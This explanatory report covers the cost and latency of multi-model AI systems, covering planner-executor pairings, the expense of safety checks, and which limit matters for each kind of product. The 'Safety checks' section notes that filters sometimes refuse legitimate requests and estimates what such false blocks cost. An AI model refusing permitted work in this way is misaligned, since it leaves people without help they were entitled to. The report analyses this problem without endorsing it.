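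Researchers tested teams in which one model plans a task and another, the executor, uses tools to carry out the plan. They used four models from providers that charge per token and four open models run on rented Nvidia H100 chips. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering tool use, medicine, finance, mathematics and software engineering. On these benchmarks, the teams with the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost combined different models. Some used providers' models for both roles, and others paired a provider's model as planner with a self-hosted executor.

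The savings come from the executor, which reads the results of every tool call. It read roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, and the median executor cost six times as much per task as its planner. If the planner costs 1 cent and the executor 6, switching to an executor that costs a fifth as much cuts the total from 7 cents to 2.2. Jiang and colleagues paired purchased and self-hosted models and matched the accuracy of the best single-model team for as little as a twelfth of the cost.

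A mixed team might look good simply because its price lies between those of a cheap team and an expensive one. Jiang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the mixed team with a random split of tasks between the two single-model teams. Suppose a cheap team solves 40% of tasks at 10 cents per task and a strong team solves 60% at 50 cents per task. Splitting the tasks equally between them solves 50% at an average of 30 cents, so a mixed team that costs 30 cents per task is an improvement only if it solves more than 50%.

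On the software benchmark, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 points. When MiniMax-M2.7 planned for GPT-5.4, the pair scored 8 points below it. On the finance benchmark, no pairing gained much because the four purchased models were about equally accurate. A company therefore has to test on its own tasks which models to pair and which one should plan.

Jiang and colleagues calculate the self-hosted prices by dividing the rent for the chips by the number of tasks completed during the test, which assumes the machines stay busy. A company with less traffic would pay more per task. The comparison also leaves out latency. Barring ties, adding it would not remove the mixed teams from the front, but it could add faster single-model teams that a company might prefer.

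Combining models can save time as well. In three case studies, including question answering and mathematics, Gravara and colleagues found that combined systems came within 2.5 to 4 points of a single large model's accuracy while cutting latency by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%.

### Safety checks

Safety checks add to the cost and response time of an AI system. Gravara and colleagues include them among their standard designs for AI systems, as filters that examine a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI runs real-time checks on GPT-5.6 and may refuse higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity. It acknowledges on its help page that these safeguards sometimes affect legitimate requests, so the checks can also lower accuracy.

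The cost of a check depends on how much text the checking model reads. Suppose a small checking model costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. It reads the prompt before the main model starts, then the prompt and the answer together at the end. Its verdicts are too short to affect the cost meaningfully.

| Request | Cost without checks | Cost of both checks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-token contracts, 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 400-token answer | $1.27 | $0.20 | 16% |
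| 500-token question, 2,000-token answer | $0.105 | $0.003 | 3% |

The long request costs proportionally more to check because most of its tokens are input, and the checker reads them twice.

The delay depends on when the checks run. A check on the prompt adds its full running time if the main model waits for the result, but adds little if the two run at once. If the system checks the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the model has finished writing. At 54 tokens per second, a 2,000-token answer would stay hidden for about 37 seconds and then appear all at once, which voters on compar:IA disliked. The company could check the answer in pieces as the model writes it, but then the user may have read the beginning of an answer that the system later blocks.

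Wrongly blocking requests can cost more than checking them. If the filter blocks one legitimate request in 200 and each block costs the company $10, the expected loss is 5 cents per request, nearly 17 times the cost of the checks on the short question. A company might therefore save money by paying for a more accurate checker, even if it is slower.

### Which limit binds in which product

The premise is true of only some products. For each kind of product, the table gives the limit that seems most likely to determine the configuration.

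| Product | Limit most likely to bind | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat for the public | The provider's cost, latency or both | OpenAI's removal of the router for free users |
| Voice agents | Latency | Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed |
| Subscription coding agents | The allowance, and occasional very long waits | Complaints about Claude Code and ChatGPT |
| Background work that replaces expert labour | Usually neither | Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed |
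| High-volume automated work | Cost | Companies that chose open models because the alternatives were too expensive |

The evidence is weakest for free chat, where the same model is both cheaper and faster, and the only account of lost users comes from an unnamed source. The evidence is strongest for background work, although running costs may matter more for an agent that handles cheap, repetitive tasks than for one that replaces experts.

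The limit that matters most can also change within one product. A programmer might prefer medium effort when watching Claude Code fix a small bug, but the highest level for a job that runs overnight. A single default cannot suit both jobs, so an effort setting is useful even if most people never change it.
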